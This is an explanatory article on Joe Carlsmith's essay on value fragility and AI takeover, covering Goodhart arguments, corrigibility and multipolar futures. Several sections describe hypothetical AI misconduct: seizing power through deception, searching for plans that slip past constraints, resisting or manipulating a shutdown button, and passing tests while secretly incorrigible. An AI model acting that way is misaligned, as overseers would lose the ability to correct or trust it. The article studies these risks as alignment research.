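# Joe Carlsmith's "Value fragility and AI takeover" (2024)

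## The claim that human value is fragile, and the argument for it

On 5 August 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Value fragility and AI takeover* on the forum LessWrong. In it he examines what he calls value fragility, the claim that if an agent optimizes the future very intensely for its own values, an agent with slightly different values should expect that future to be nearly worthless. Carlsmith separates several versions of the claim and works out what each one depends on. He then considers how much the claim adds to the case for expecting AI systems to seize power from humans. He presents the essay as a loose set of reflections and leaves open whether value is fragile.

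### A future with one thing missing

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He would welcome a future of strange, nonhuman beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he argued that such a future comes about only if whatever steers events wants it to, and that most possible goals lead somewhere much duller. His standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns all available matter into them.

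The essay's more interesting examples are minds whose values are much closer to ours than a desire for paperclips is. One has almost every human value except boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what those feelings refer to, so it feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third has everything except the value we place on conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this last case is possible. He thought there was more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

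Yudkowsky rejects the natural objection that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to value novelty. He argues from the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. An efficient maximizer explores only as long as exploring is useful, then settles on the best option it has found. He considers the human wish for a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake a quirk of our evolution. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to a book he co-wrote in 2025, addresses the same hope that AIs would inevitably value variety.

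The 2009 essay gives little evidence by itself, and Yudkowsky did not intend it to stand alone. He wrote that the supporting arguments ran through about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, and he assumed that his readers knew them. Elsewhere he made a stronger claim, that if someone began mutating an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. The essay's three examples do not establish this claim about small errors in many directions, because each example removes a whole dimension of value.

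### Why a small target matters

The case for pessimism combines the fragility claim with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a superintelligence could pursue more or less any goal. Orthogonality implies only that bad goals are possible. Carlsmith points out that a gun can also shoot at many targets, and people still manage to aim guns. Disaster becomes likely with the further premise that good-enough goals are a tiny and finicky part of the space of goals. If that is true, the builders of a superintelligence have to find values that lead somewhere good under extreme optimization and then instill exactly those values, and a mistake at either stage would mean losing the future.

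Another argument for pessimism is that we may aim so badly that we would miss even a large target. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely mostly on this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), training a mind on data reveals little about what it will want outside the training context, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.

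Yudkowsky acknowledges the change of emphasis. In a footnote to a 2025 essay on whether alien AI motivations can be safe, Carlsmith quotes him as saying that the book "does not go very hard" on the old fragility thesis, because current technology is too crude to produce a close miss, such as an AI that cares about love, fun and consciousness but not music. Yudkowsky instead expects an AI that gets some terms of its goal roughly right in training and then pursues extremes far from what its makers hoped.

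So refuting fragility would leave much of the 2025 argument standing. Refuting the 2025 argument would also leave the question of fragility open, because the better developers get at giving AIs the values they intend, the more they need to know whether slightly wrong values are good enough.

### The argument from extremal Goodhart

In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), Carlsmith describes the closest thing he has seen to a general argument for fragility, beyond the examples. It draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. The relevant one is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy correlates with the target in ordinary cases, but the correlation breaks down at extreme values of the proxy.

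In his version of the argument, Carlsmith compares a true utility function, which scores every possible future by how good it is, with a slightly wrong one. The two scores are correlated within a restricted range of futures, but extreme optimization searches much harder over a much larger space, where the correlation fails. Learning that a future has the highest possible score on the wrong function then gives you no information about its true score, so your best guess is the average true score of a future picked at random. Most people would consider such a future, a random arrangement of matter and energy, to be worth about nothing.

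Carlsmith says that this argument is not conclusive. It depends almost entirely on the claim that the correlation fails, and he notes that this claim needs a much fuller account of when and why that happens.

Carlsmith also notes that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They share bodies, genes and thinking styles, and read the same blogs. Yet if each had total power over the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure might also want very different universes. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share the same stations through the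 middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map. The systems agree about theft and charity because people fitted all of them to the same everyday cases.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should distrust everyone, including the person you will be after reading a moving book. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. But then anyone who uses extremal Goodhart against AI alone needs to name something that keeps people's values similar at the extremes and does not do the same for AIs. The obvious candidate is that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a strong, convenient and so far undefended empirical hypothesis. One can also reply that AIs differ from us far more than we differ from each other. That is plausible, but the argument as stated does not take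 the size of the difference into account.

### When the correlation breaks

The word "correlation" leaves a lot unspecified, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real AI. Suppose every option has a true value V, but an optimizer sees only a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The correlation between U and V is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and an option with score u has an expected true value of u/2.

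If the optimizer picks the highest-scoring of a million options, the best V in the pool averages about 4.9. The best U averages √2 times that, about 6.9, and the winner's expected V is half its U, or roughly 3.4. That is 71% of the best V available. This share stays the same however many options there are, so the winner's expected V keeps rising as the pool grows, reaching about 4.3 with a billion options.

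The result changes if V stays normal but the error is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common (here, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1). The correlation between U and V is still 0.71, but among a million options, the top score typically comes from an error of around 70. The top-scoring option's expected true value is about 0.06, compared with 0 for the average option. With a billion options, it drops to about 0.006. Harder search was worthwhile in the normal case, but here it leaves the chosen option almost no better than average, even though the correlation is the same.

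*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) explains why. If value and error have thin tails, very large amounts of either are so rare that a high total most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. If they have heavy tails, it most likely comes from an enormous amount of one and an ordinary amount of the other. Optimizing for a high total then mostly increases the component with the heavier tail, so things go well if that component is the true value.

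The formal statement appears in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Let V and X be independent and let V have a finite mean. Let X be subexponential, which roughly means that when two draws have a huge sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it. And let the tail of V be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. Then

lim E[V | X + V ≥ t] = E[V] as t → ∞.

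As the required proxy score rises, the expected true value approaches its overall average. If instead the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential, in a suitably regular way, and V has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit.

The first result has the same form as Carlsmith's conclusion that a maximal score on the wrong measure gives no information about the score on the true one. It also supplies a condition of the kind he said was missing. This leaves open how far the result supports the claim that human value is fragile.

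A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic", since doing no better than not optimizing is hardly a catastrophe. Whether the objection is fair depends on what the average option is. It is fair if the options are a set of plans and the average plan changes little. But the fragility claim requires the options to be every possible arrangement of matter. In that case the average is a dead universe, and ending up there means losing everything we have.

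The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Thomas and Kwa class their model as "regressional" Goodhart, which comes from selecting on noise, rather than extremal Goodhart. A reviewer of the post gives an example of what the model leaves out. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy humans, but they don't in a world where lifeless replicas of humans far outnumber humans. This kind of error is systematic, and it grows as the world moves away from the cases that made the proxy look good. Thomas and Kwa also point out that an optimized plan is never worse in expectation than a random one under independence, but can be without it, even when the evaluator has no overall bias.

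There is a little evidence on which case describes real systems. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written token sequences and also searched directly for sequences with extremely high rewards. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result, which is mildly reassuring about the training methods of the time. But these were small models scoring short texts, and the researchers think that independence fails in practice. It would be a stretch to infer anything from these results about a superintelligence choosing among futures.

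### Values with a part left out

A different line of formal work fits Yudkowsky's examples better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a set of features that compete for limited resources, each with a minimum level. True utility depends on all of the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. They prove that if optimizing the proxy converges, it converges to a state where every omitted feature is at its minimum, because moving resources from an omitted feature to one the proxy includes raises the proxy.

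The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, so total utility is 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, which has a utility of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, which has a utility of 4.

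Neth uses the case to show the limits of the theorems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if some omitted feature can fall low enough. If beauty could fall to −100, the same optimizer would end near −96. With a floor at zero, the optimizer cannot do much damage. Their condition also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, which Neth finds implausible. He instead proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when the present world has some of an omitted feature and every feasible world with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present one. Under that condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Consciousness surely meets the condition, and boredom probably does too if eternal repetition is as bad as Yudkowsky thinks.

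None of this covers a value system that omits nothing but is slightly wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued informally that an optimizer will often push the variables missing from its objective to extremes. Carlsmith does not think this remark comes close to establishing fragility in general.

### What counts as slightly different

The AI researcher Katja Grace had questioned this point some years earlier. She observed that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of "slightly different". You could similarly say that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But machine-learning systems that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. They make other kinds of errors, and most of the results look like ordinary people.

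John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "slightly" is meaningless without a measure of distance. Two descriptions that are close in terms of human concepts may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, or vice versa. He granted that value might be quite robust to small steps between human concepts, but argued that it is certainly fragile under many mathematically simple measures, and that nobody knows how to write down the measure humans use.

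Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought that both had left something out. He argued that fragility is how much the final outcome changes when you alter the motives of the key actors, given a particular process that leads from motives to outcomes. Releasing an all-out maximizer with a flawed goal may lose us everything, but giving the same goal to a milder optimizer, or to one of many systems that people can still correct, may not. People who disagree about whether value is fragile may therefore be disagreeing about how AI will arrive.

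Wentworth prefers to leave that process out of the definition so that one answer can apply to many scenarios. In the exchange that followed, the two arrived at a formulation both could use: which changes to a utility function leave its maximum close to the original maximum, given limits on which worlds are reachable?

If we leave beauty out of the goal in Neth's example, the optimizer achieves 64% of the best possible total. If we include beauty but give happiness double its proper weight, it ends with about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, which is 97% of the best. Allowing beauty to fall to −100 ruins the first result but doesn't change the second. Doubling a weight does far less damage here than omitting beauty, though it sounds like a larger mistake than forgetting one item on a long list.

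The fragility claim is also ambiguous about how much optimization is involved. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two claims that are easily confused. The first is that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization power, and the second is that a single amount is dangerous for all of them. The first could be true even if a mildly misspecified goal became dangerous only with far more optimization power than anyone will build.

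## What Carlsmith means by value fragility, and when it fails

Carlsmith begins with the fragility of human value, which he thinks is the version most people take away from discussions of AI risk. This is the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to lead to futures that humans would consider worthless. The argument from extremal Goodhart isn't specific to humans, so he extends the claim to any two agents, A and B, whose values-on-reflection differ slightly. He uses "value fragility" to mean that, by default, B should expect to find little value in a future that A has optimized very hard.

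An agent's values-on-reflection are the consistent values it would endorse after an idealized process of thinking them over. Nobody has spelled out exactly what that process is. Carlsmith thinks the problems with this notion are reasonably serious, but mostly ignores them for simplicity.

### Differences before and after reflection

Real agents start with a jumble of desires, preferences and moral convictions, and two agents who differ at the start might still agree after reflection. Carlsmith therefore separates value fragility from the claim that if two agents' psychologies differ slightly in ways that bear on their values, the values they would endorse on reflection will differ at least somewhat too. He calls this second claim "extremely non-convergent reflection."

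Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose people with very different temperaments and upbringings would all accept the same moral theory after enough thought, but optimizing hard for a slightly different theory would ruin the future. Value is then fragile even though reflection converges, and these people have nothing to fear from one another's ideals. Now suppose two sisters reflect and still disagree about how much beauty matters compared with happiness. Their values haven't converged, but each may think the other's ideal future almost as good as her own. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, an optimizer that counted happiness double still achieved 97% of the best possible total.

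If both claims are true, they support what Carlsmith calls real-world divergence. You would then expect a future optimized for someone else's values-on-reflection to be quite low in value by your own, even if their psychology differs only slightly from yours. Since people nearly always differ at least slightly, this would apply even to your closest friends.

Carlsmith's best guess is that extremely non-convergent reflection is false, at least on the most common ideas of what reflection involves, because he expects small variations on a single person to end up with the same values in many cases. When he tries to picture the optimal futures of various humans, he also would not be surprised to find them "pretty great" by his own reflective standards. He offers both views as hunches, and the first concerns only variations on one person. Even if they would agree, humanity as a whole might not,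 and seven months earlier Carlsmith had called general human convergence a convenient and undefended hypothesis.

Agents might also fail to optimize for their values-on-reflection at all. Carlsmith gives a rough reason to expect sophisticated agents to optimize for them, which is that ignoring these values is a mistake if they are the standard for what an agent should do. But the worry doesn't depend on this, because humans lose just as much if an AI fills the universe with paperclips when it would have preferred staples on reflection. He therefore suggests a definition that leaves out reflection: given two value systems that are at least slightly different, a future optimized intensely according to one will be quite low in value according to the other.

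One problem with this revision is that unreflective values can contradict each other, which makes it unclear what optimizing for them would mean. The revision also makes two changes that Carlsmith doesn't discuss. First, "at least slightly different" includes values that are far apart. This closes a gap in the case for real-world divergence, because reflection might turn a small psychological difference into a large difference in values. Second, the revision drops "by default", so a single counterexample refutes the claim as written.

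### Counterexamples

Carlsmith's simplest counterexample has two agents. The first wants to make at least one paperclip, and the second wants to make as many as possible. A universe full of paperclips would fully satisfy the first agent, but a universe with only one would give the second almost nothing it wants.

So fragility can hold in one direction and fail in the other. This matters because Carlsmith wants to ask how an AI would rate a human future, as well as how humans would rate an AI's. If "slightly different" is symmetric (B's values differ slightly from A's whenever A's differ slightly from B's), the general claim applies both ways, and a human and a slightly misaligned AI should each expect to find the other's ideal future nearly worthless. For any particular pair, though, you have to check each direction separately.

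Fragility also doesn't seem to apply to people who mainly want certain things, such as suffering, not to exist. Most ways of arranging the universe contain little suffering, so these people would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. Here too the failure can be one-sided, since a negative utilitarian should have little objection to a universe of pure bliss, but a classical utilitarian would consider the negative utilitarian's empty universe an immense waste.

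The remaining counterexample is niceness, where A places intrinsic weight on how things go by B's values. A little niceness may be enough if B's values are resource-satiable, since A can satisfy B almost fully while giving up little. A little may achieve very little if B wants as much matter and energy as possible. The weight also has to be large enough to change what A does. Carlsmith points out that you might wish to be nice to every ant, other things being equal, but never act on it because you have too many other priorities.

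Niceness may itself be fragile. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith is sympathetic to the concern that niceness is a narrow target, and that an AI optimizing hard for it would need exactly the right kind. That would be a serious limitation, because the other two counterexamples give humans little reassurance. Most of us want many good things to exist, and would not be satisfied with a single paperclip or a universe of rocks.

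### What the paperclip picture assumes

Even if value is fragile in theory, its fragility matters in practice only if real agents optimize intensely enough. On the standard view, a superintelligence does this automatically, because a mind that powerful will push the world to extremes whatever its values are. Carlsmith suspects that this view is incomplete and that desires can differ in ways unrelated to the agent's power. He thinks the paperclip maximizer example makes these differences easy to miss because it includes several assumptions about an AI's values.

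One assumption is that the AI has a utility function, a single consistent way of scoring possible histories of the universe, and always maximizes it. The usual defense is a set of coherence arguments, which hold that an agent without such a function will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for no gain. Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much about real systems from these arguments. Even if inconsistent agents lose something this way, the loss may be small. He observes that charisma and energy currently matter far more to a person's success than immunity to clever sequences of bets.

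The paperclip maximizer also cares only about consequences. Any story about AI takeover requires an AI that cares about consequences to some extent, but such an AI might still refuse to do certain things regardless of the results.

The AI's values are also linear in resources, so twice as much matter is worth twice as much. An AI with many desires may spend most of its resources on whichever desire benefits most from having more, but this assumes that at least one of them keeps benefiting. An AI that gets 99% of the available utility from a small amount of resources, and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%, has quite different incentives from an AI with linear values.

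A paperclip maximizer also has an unlimited time horizon: it values a paperclip in a billion years as much as one today. Developers have commercial reasons to want AIs that can plan over several years, but Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to want one that optimizes the entire future of the universe.

Finally, the paperclip maximizer values only one thing, whereas an AI could value many things in complicated ways, as humans do. This wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, because the AI might value nothing that we do, or it might value some of the same things but get more utility from spending its resources on the others. Variety alone doesn't help either. A universe full of the digits of pi would be no better than one full of paperclips, even though the digits never settle into a repeating pattern.

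Researchers have written a small literature on "soft optimization" and "low-impact" agents, trying to describe how a superintelligence could avoid optimizing so hard. If that is possible, humans with superintelligent help might also choose a mildly optimized future. Carlsmith wonders, half-jokingly, whether they should want one, since "less optimized" sounds like it means "worse", moral uncertainty aside.

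### How much optimization it takes

With paperclips, even mild optimization causes the problem. People who mildly pursue human values still make very few paperclips, and an AI that mildly pursues paperclips still produces almost nothing that people value. But these values are far more than slightly different, and Carlsmith worries that constantly using the example biases the discussion toward fragility. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, a common formula for how chatbots should behave, but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear how much optimization, and in which situations, would make such an AI act very differently from one with the right concepts.

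Average and total utilitarianism, another of Carlsmith's pairs, show how similar values can lead to different choices. Suppose a person with r units of resources has a welfare of ln r, so a life with one unit is neutral. There are a million units to share. If the population is fixed, total welfare is average welfare multiplied by a constant, so the same choice is always best under both theories.

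If the optimizer also chooses the population size, a total utilitarian creates about 368,000 people, each with 2.7 units and a welfare of 1. An average utilitarian creates one person, who gets all the units and has a welfare of 13.8. The average utilitarian's world has about 0.004% of the highest possible total welfare, while the total utilitarian's world has about 7% of the highest possible average.

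The optimizers try equally hard in both cases, and only their options differ. Carlsmith says that pursuing values within a restricted search space might count as "mild" optimization. If so, developers could keep optimization mild by limiting what an AI can do, even if they can't make it less determined.

### Motives that reject actions

Carlsmith develops these ideas further in his 2025 essay, where he grants a form of value fragility for the sake of argument. In this version, if an AI has long-term consequentialist values that are not exactly right, and that give no real weight to anything exactly right, optimizing for them extremely hard creates a world that is roughly worthless to humans. He also accepts that current training methods probably can't produce exactly right values.

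Carlsmith replies that developers should not try to build an AI that needs such values. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between sovereign and corrigible AI. A sovereign AI has values so good that people can safely let it optimize the future without being able to stop it. A corrigible AI accepts correction and does not seize power, even if its values are not exactly right. It needs motives that reject certain actions, and Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate more error.

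These motives are non-consequentialist, meaning that they concern the kind of action taken rather than its results. Someone with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimize the number of lies. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would obey an instruction to shut down, even though it can't follow any more instructions afterward. It might still work toward a distant goal, but only because someone told it to.

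Carlsmith's main example compares two AIs that differ in one respect. One cares about honesty, which stops it from seizing power by deception. The other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behavior in training and testing but diverges from honesty in some other cases. If the honest AI is safe, the schmonest one may be safe too, because it might also reject deception in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. People's concepts of honesty also differ. If Bob and Sally disagree about what counts as honest in some bizarre hypothetical cases, it doesn't follow that Bob will deceive you in an unusual situation where you would trust Sally.

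Carlsmith makes a similar point about pictures of cats. His intuition is that recognizing cats, even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, requires a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible, because recognition doesn't push the concept to its extremes. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, especially on pictures designed to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use. He thinks rejecting dangerous actions is more like recognizing cats.

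Carlsmith gives two answers to the objection that an AI might try to be as honest as possible, which would still push its concept of honesty to extremes. First, an honest person usually rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Second, even if the most schmonest action is very different from the most honest one, there is no particular reason for it to involve taking over the world. Long-term goals do provide such a reason, because power helps to achieve almost any of them. He admits that this second answer is weaker if the AI also has a separate long-term goal and schmonesty is the only thing restraining it.

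*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* therefore defines a separate claim, the fragility of corrigibility. According to this claim, if some decision criteria make an advanced AI corrigible in real situations unlike its training, then slightly different criteria that led to identical behavior in training and testing would probably lead to a catastrophic attempt to gain power. Carlsmith knows of no good argument for this, though he would like to see one. He guesses that corrigibility is less dangerously fragile than long-term consequentialist values.

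### Where the constraints could fail

Carlsmith concedes that motives of this kind could fail in several ways. The best known is the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. If you stop an AI from lying in pursuit of its goal, it may find a way to take over without lying, and if you forbid more actions, it may find a plan that nobody thought to forbid.

This objection challenges the comparison with recognizing cats. If a constraint fails to catch one harmful plan in 10,000, an AI that considers a single harmful plan will almost certainly reject it. But if the AI searches through a million harmful plans that would advance its goal, about 100 will get past the constraint, and it can choose the best of them. With only 1,000 such plans, the chance that any gets through is about 10%, if the errors are independent. A good classifier can therefore be a poor safeguard against an AI that searches for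 the classifier's mistakes. Carlsmith's answer relies partly on restricting the AI's options, which he thinks is feasible for AIs of intermediate ability.

Constraints can also carry too little weight. An AI that is somewhat averse to lying may still lie if doing so would give it control of the world. If the prohibition is absolute, the AI might become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says counts as a lie, or face a choice in which every option breaks some rule. Carlsmith prefers a finite weight, but developers would have to get it roughly right, because the AI would be dangerous if the weight were too low and useless if it were too high.

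Finally, the motives may generalize badly. An AI's concept of lying might stop making sense once the AI understands the world very differently, much as a concept defined using Newtonian physics might not survive the discovery of quantum mechanics. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Scott Alexander pictures an AI's morals as a landscape with peaks at the situations it met in training and troughs in between. He suggests an AI could be well behaved on short tasks but not on long ones, because nobody has time to train it on examples that last for years.

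Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about corrigibility than Carlsmith is. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that training will produce brittle proxies for corrigibility, which look good at first but are subtly wrong in ways that become severe as the AI gets smarter. They also call corrigibility "anti-natural", because the kind of thinking that gets around obstacles to solve a hard problem will also get around a programmer's safeguards.

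Part of their confidence comes from failed attempts to design a corrigible agent on paper, which they describe in material reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025). Suppose that an AI maximizes U₁, its score for ordinary work, until someone presses a button, and then maximizes U₂, its score for shutting down cleanly. While it is maximizing U₁, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. You could instead have it maximize a function V, which equals U₁ if nobody ever presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. But then it will try to bring about whichever case gives it the higher score.

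You could rescale the functions so that the AI expects, say, 10 points whether or not it is shut down. This works only until one of those expected scores changes. If a setback reduces its expected score for ordinary work to 6, the AI gains 4 points by getting someone to shut it down, perhaps by frightening them.

Carlsmith thinks this line of research has focused too narrowly on agents that maximize a consistent utility function. An AI that simply refuses to interfere with the button isn't maximizing V, so these failures don't show that it would misbehave. But he accepts the underlying tension, because an AI that can't break the law will, other things being equal, find it harder to make money for its owner. The disagreement is over whether a constraint can hold under that pressure in a very capable AI pursuing difficult goals.

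A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that it can, and objects to setting the AI's planning against its constraints at all. The commenter would prefer to give the AI the main goal of empowering the people it works for, an approach developed by the researcher Max Harms. An AI with roughly this goal might even help correct its own flaws.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument for optimism, in effect denying that corrigibility is fragile. He thinks an AI with approximate knowledge of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants that knowledge to improve. A range of slightly wrong motives would then lead toward the right ones.

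*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this with an analogy to a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. Testing will reveal leaks and poor balance, but the ship must also survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI training. Training an AI against added examples of bad behavior may fix the cause, or it may only teach the AI to pass the tests.

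Carlsmith proposes reducing the difference between the lake and the ocean. He would like developers to make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, and then to test it extensively at that level before giving it more freedom. The critique of Christiano's view discusses a related plan, in which developers keep training the AI as its situation gradually changes, and predicts that this would help very little. By then the AI would be a better researcher than any human, and if it discovered that it would rather not be corrigible, it could recognize the tests and pass them anyway.

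## Whether a future with many powerful agents would be less fragile

In most of the examples so far, one agent controls the future. Carlsmith also considers multipolar futures, where many agents with different values shape what happens and no single agent is in control. Many people have the intuition that slightly wrong values would do less damage there. Carlsmith says he hasn't found a strong argument for this, and he invites readers who share the intuition to spell one out.

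Anyone who argues that a future with many powerful agents would be less fragile has to refute what Carlsmith calls multipolar value fragility. This claim concerns an agent A and a large set of other agents, each with values-on-reflection at least slightly different from A's. If the other agents intensely optimize a multipolar future for their own values-on-reflection, A should expect by default to find that future very low in value. The claim assumes that the other agents hold all the power, so pointing out that A would probably get a small share of the universe doesn't refute it.

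### Many agents that act as one

One argument for the claim relies on a premise that Carlsmith calls multipolar-unipolar equivalence. On this premise, many agents optimizing together are equivalent, with respect to fragility, to one agent that optimizes intensely and has values at least slightly different from A's. Ordinary value fragility then implies that A will find the result nearly worthless.

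Conflict is wasteful, so rival agents might end up behaving like one agent. They could all do better by agreeing to maximize a merged utility function that gives some weight to each agent's values. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compares this with two corporations deciding whether to trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily than humans do, and on a larger scale.

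The argument assumes that the agents can settle on one of the many possible mergers. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer agree to maximize the total number of paperclips and staples, which each take the same amount of metal to make. Every split of the metal then scores equally well, but if a staple counts for even slightly more than a paperclip, the merged agent makes only staples. The two still have to bargain over who gets what, and bargaining can fail. They also need a way to make binding commitments, or either could back out once it was strong enough to win alone.

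The assumption about aggregation, that the merged values differ from A's, can fail because merging can remove the difference. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, suppose A values the sum of the two, while one powerful agent cares only about happiness and another only about beauty. Either agent alone would achieve 64% of the highest possible sum. If they merge with equal weights, they maximize the sum itself, so A gets 100% even though neither agent has A's values. Each agent gets about 78% of what it could have had with full control. This works because the two agents together value everything A does, in the right proportions. If A also valued consciousness but neither agent did, the merged agent wouldn't value it either.

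Carlsmith questions whether real agents would merge. He says that predictions about an actual multipolar world need separate evidence, which the existence of gains from trade doesn't provide.

### Dividing the universe

In the other argument, the agents divide the universe rather than merge, and each optimizes its own part as intensely as a sole ruler would have optimized the whole. Some regions fill with paperclips, others with staples and the rest with thumbtacks, plus whatever infrastructure keeps the peace. If A cares about none of these, this is no better than a universe full of paperclips.

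This assumes that the agents can agree on borders and trust each other to respect them, that they have little effect on one another's choices, and that A judges the whole by adding up the parts. Carlsmith questions whether a lasting balance of power would lead to such a division, or anything equivalent to it, by default.

Even a strict division can help some outsiders, if a few of the powerful agents have values that A finds tolerable. Suppose one agent in ten would create a universe half as good as possible by A's standards, and the rest would create worthless ones. If a random agent takes control of everything, A has a 10% chance of getting 50% of the possible value. If many such agents divide the universe equally, A gets 5% for certain. The expected value is the same if A's values are linear in resources. But if A's values are resource-satiable, so that a small part of the universe nearly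 satisfies them, division is far better because it removes the risk of getting nothing.

### Three reasons for hope

Carlsmith considers three possible sources of the intuition that multipolarity helps. One is that with many agents in power, somebody is more likely to share your values. He replies that this doesn't make multipolar value fragility false, since the claim only covers cases where nobody shares your values. An exact match is also unlikely, especially if small psychological differences survive reflection.

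Checks on power might also prevent extreme optimization. Perhaps the damage happens when an agent goes from 90% of its potential utility to 99.9999%, and rivals stop it from getting that far. Carlsmith has trouble thinking of a convincing example. He also points out that the most utility an agent can get always depends on its options, whether or not it has rivals.

The earlier comparison of average and total utilitarianism offers a candidate. The average utilitarian gave all million units of resources to a single person, which is nearly worthless to a total utilitarian. If rivals take half of the resources, the average utilitarian still creates one very rich person, and the result is no better by total utilitarian standards. But suppose that 100,000 people already exist, and the rivals, for reasons of their own, forbid anyone to change the size of the population. The average utilitarian then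 does best by giving each person ten units, which achieves about 63% of the best possible total, even though no total utilitarian has any power. The ban helps because it rules out the kind of option the two theories disagree about. A check that only reduces how much an agent controls may not help.

The last possibility is that the agents "rub up against each other" instead of only retreating to their own territory, and that this produces something healthier. Carlsmith asks why the result should be better by A's standards when A isn't one of these agents. Still, he thinks the idea deserves more work, because a picture of separate rational agents may miss something about collective intelligence and the value of ecosystems.

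### Replies from two readers

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett asks readers to imagine an entirely selfish person and, as a group, everyone else in the world. The group is millions or billions of times more powerful and doesn't share the person's values, even on reflection. It could easily kill the person and take everything they own. Laws, moral norms and respect for other people usually prevent this, and the selfish person does fairly well by their own standards. Barnett hopes that misaligned AIs would similarly leave humans some autonomy and enough resources for an acceptable life.

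This is a reason to want a multipolar future, but it addresses a different question, because the selfish person owns things and can act on their own values, so somebody with exactly A's values has a share of power. The example also depends on how much A wants. A person who mainly wants a comfortable life can get most of it with a billionth of the world's resources, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would get only about a billionth of what they could have had.

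The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt comes closer to what Carlsmith asked for. He thinks that the intuition about multipolar futures is partly evidence against value fragility in general, and that people haven't fully accounted for it. People think of writing down precise goals when they imagine one agent in charge, but of setting up a process from which good outcomes emerge when they imagine many. He concludes that value is "kind of fragile" rather than extremely fragile, so it helps to have several chances to get things right.

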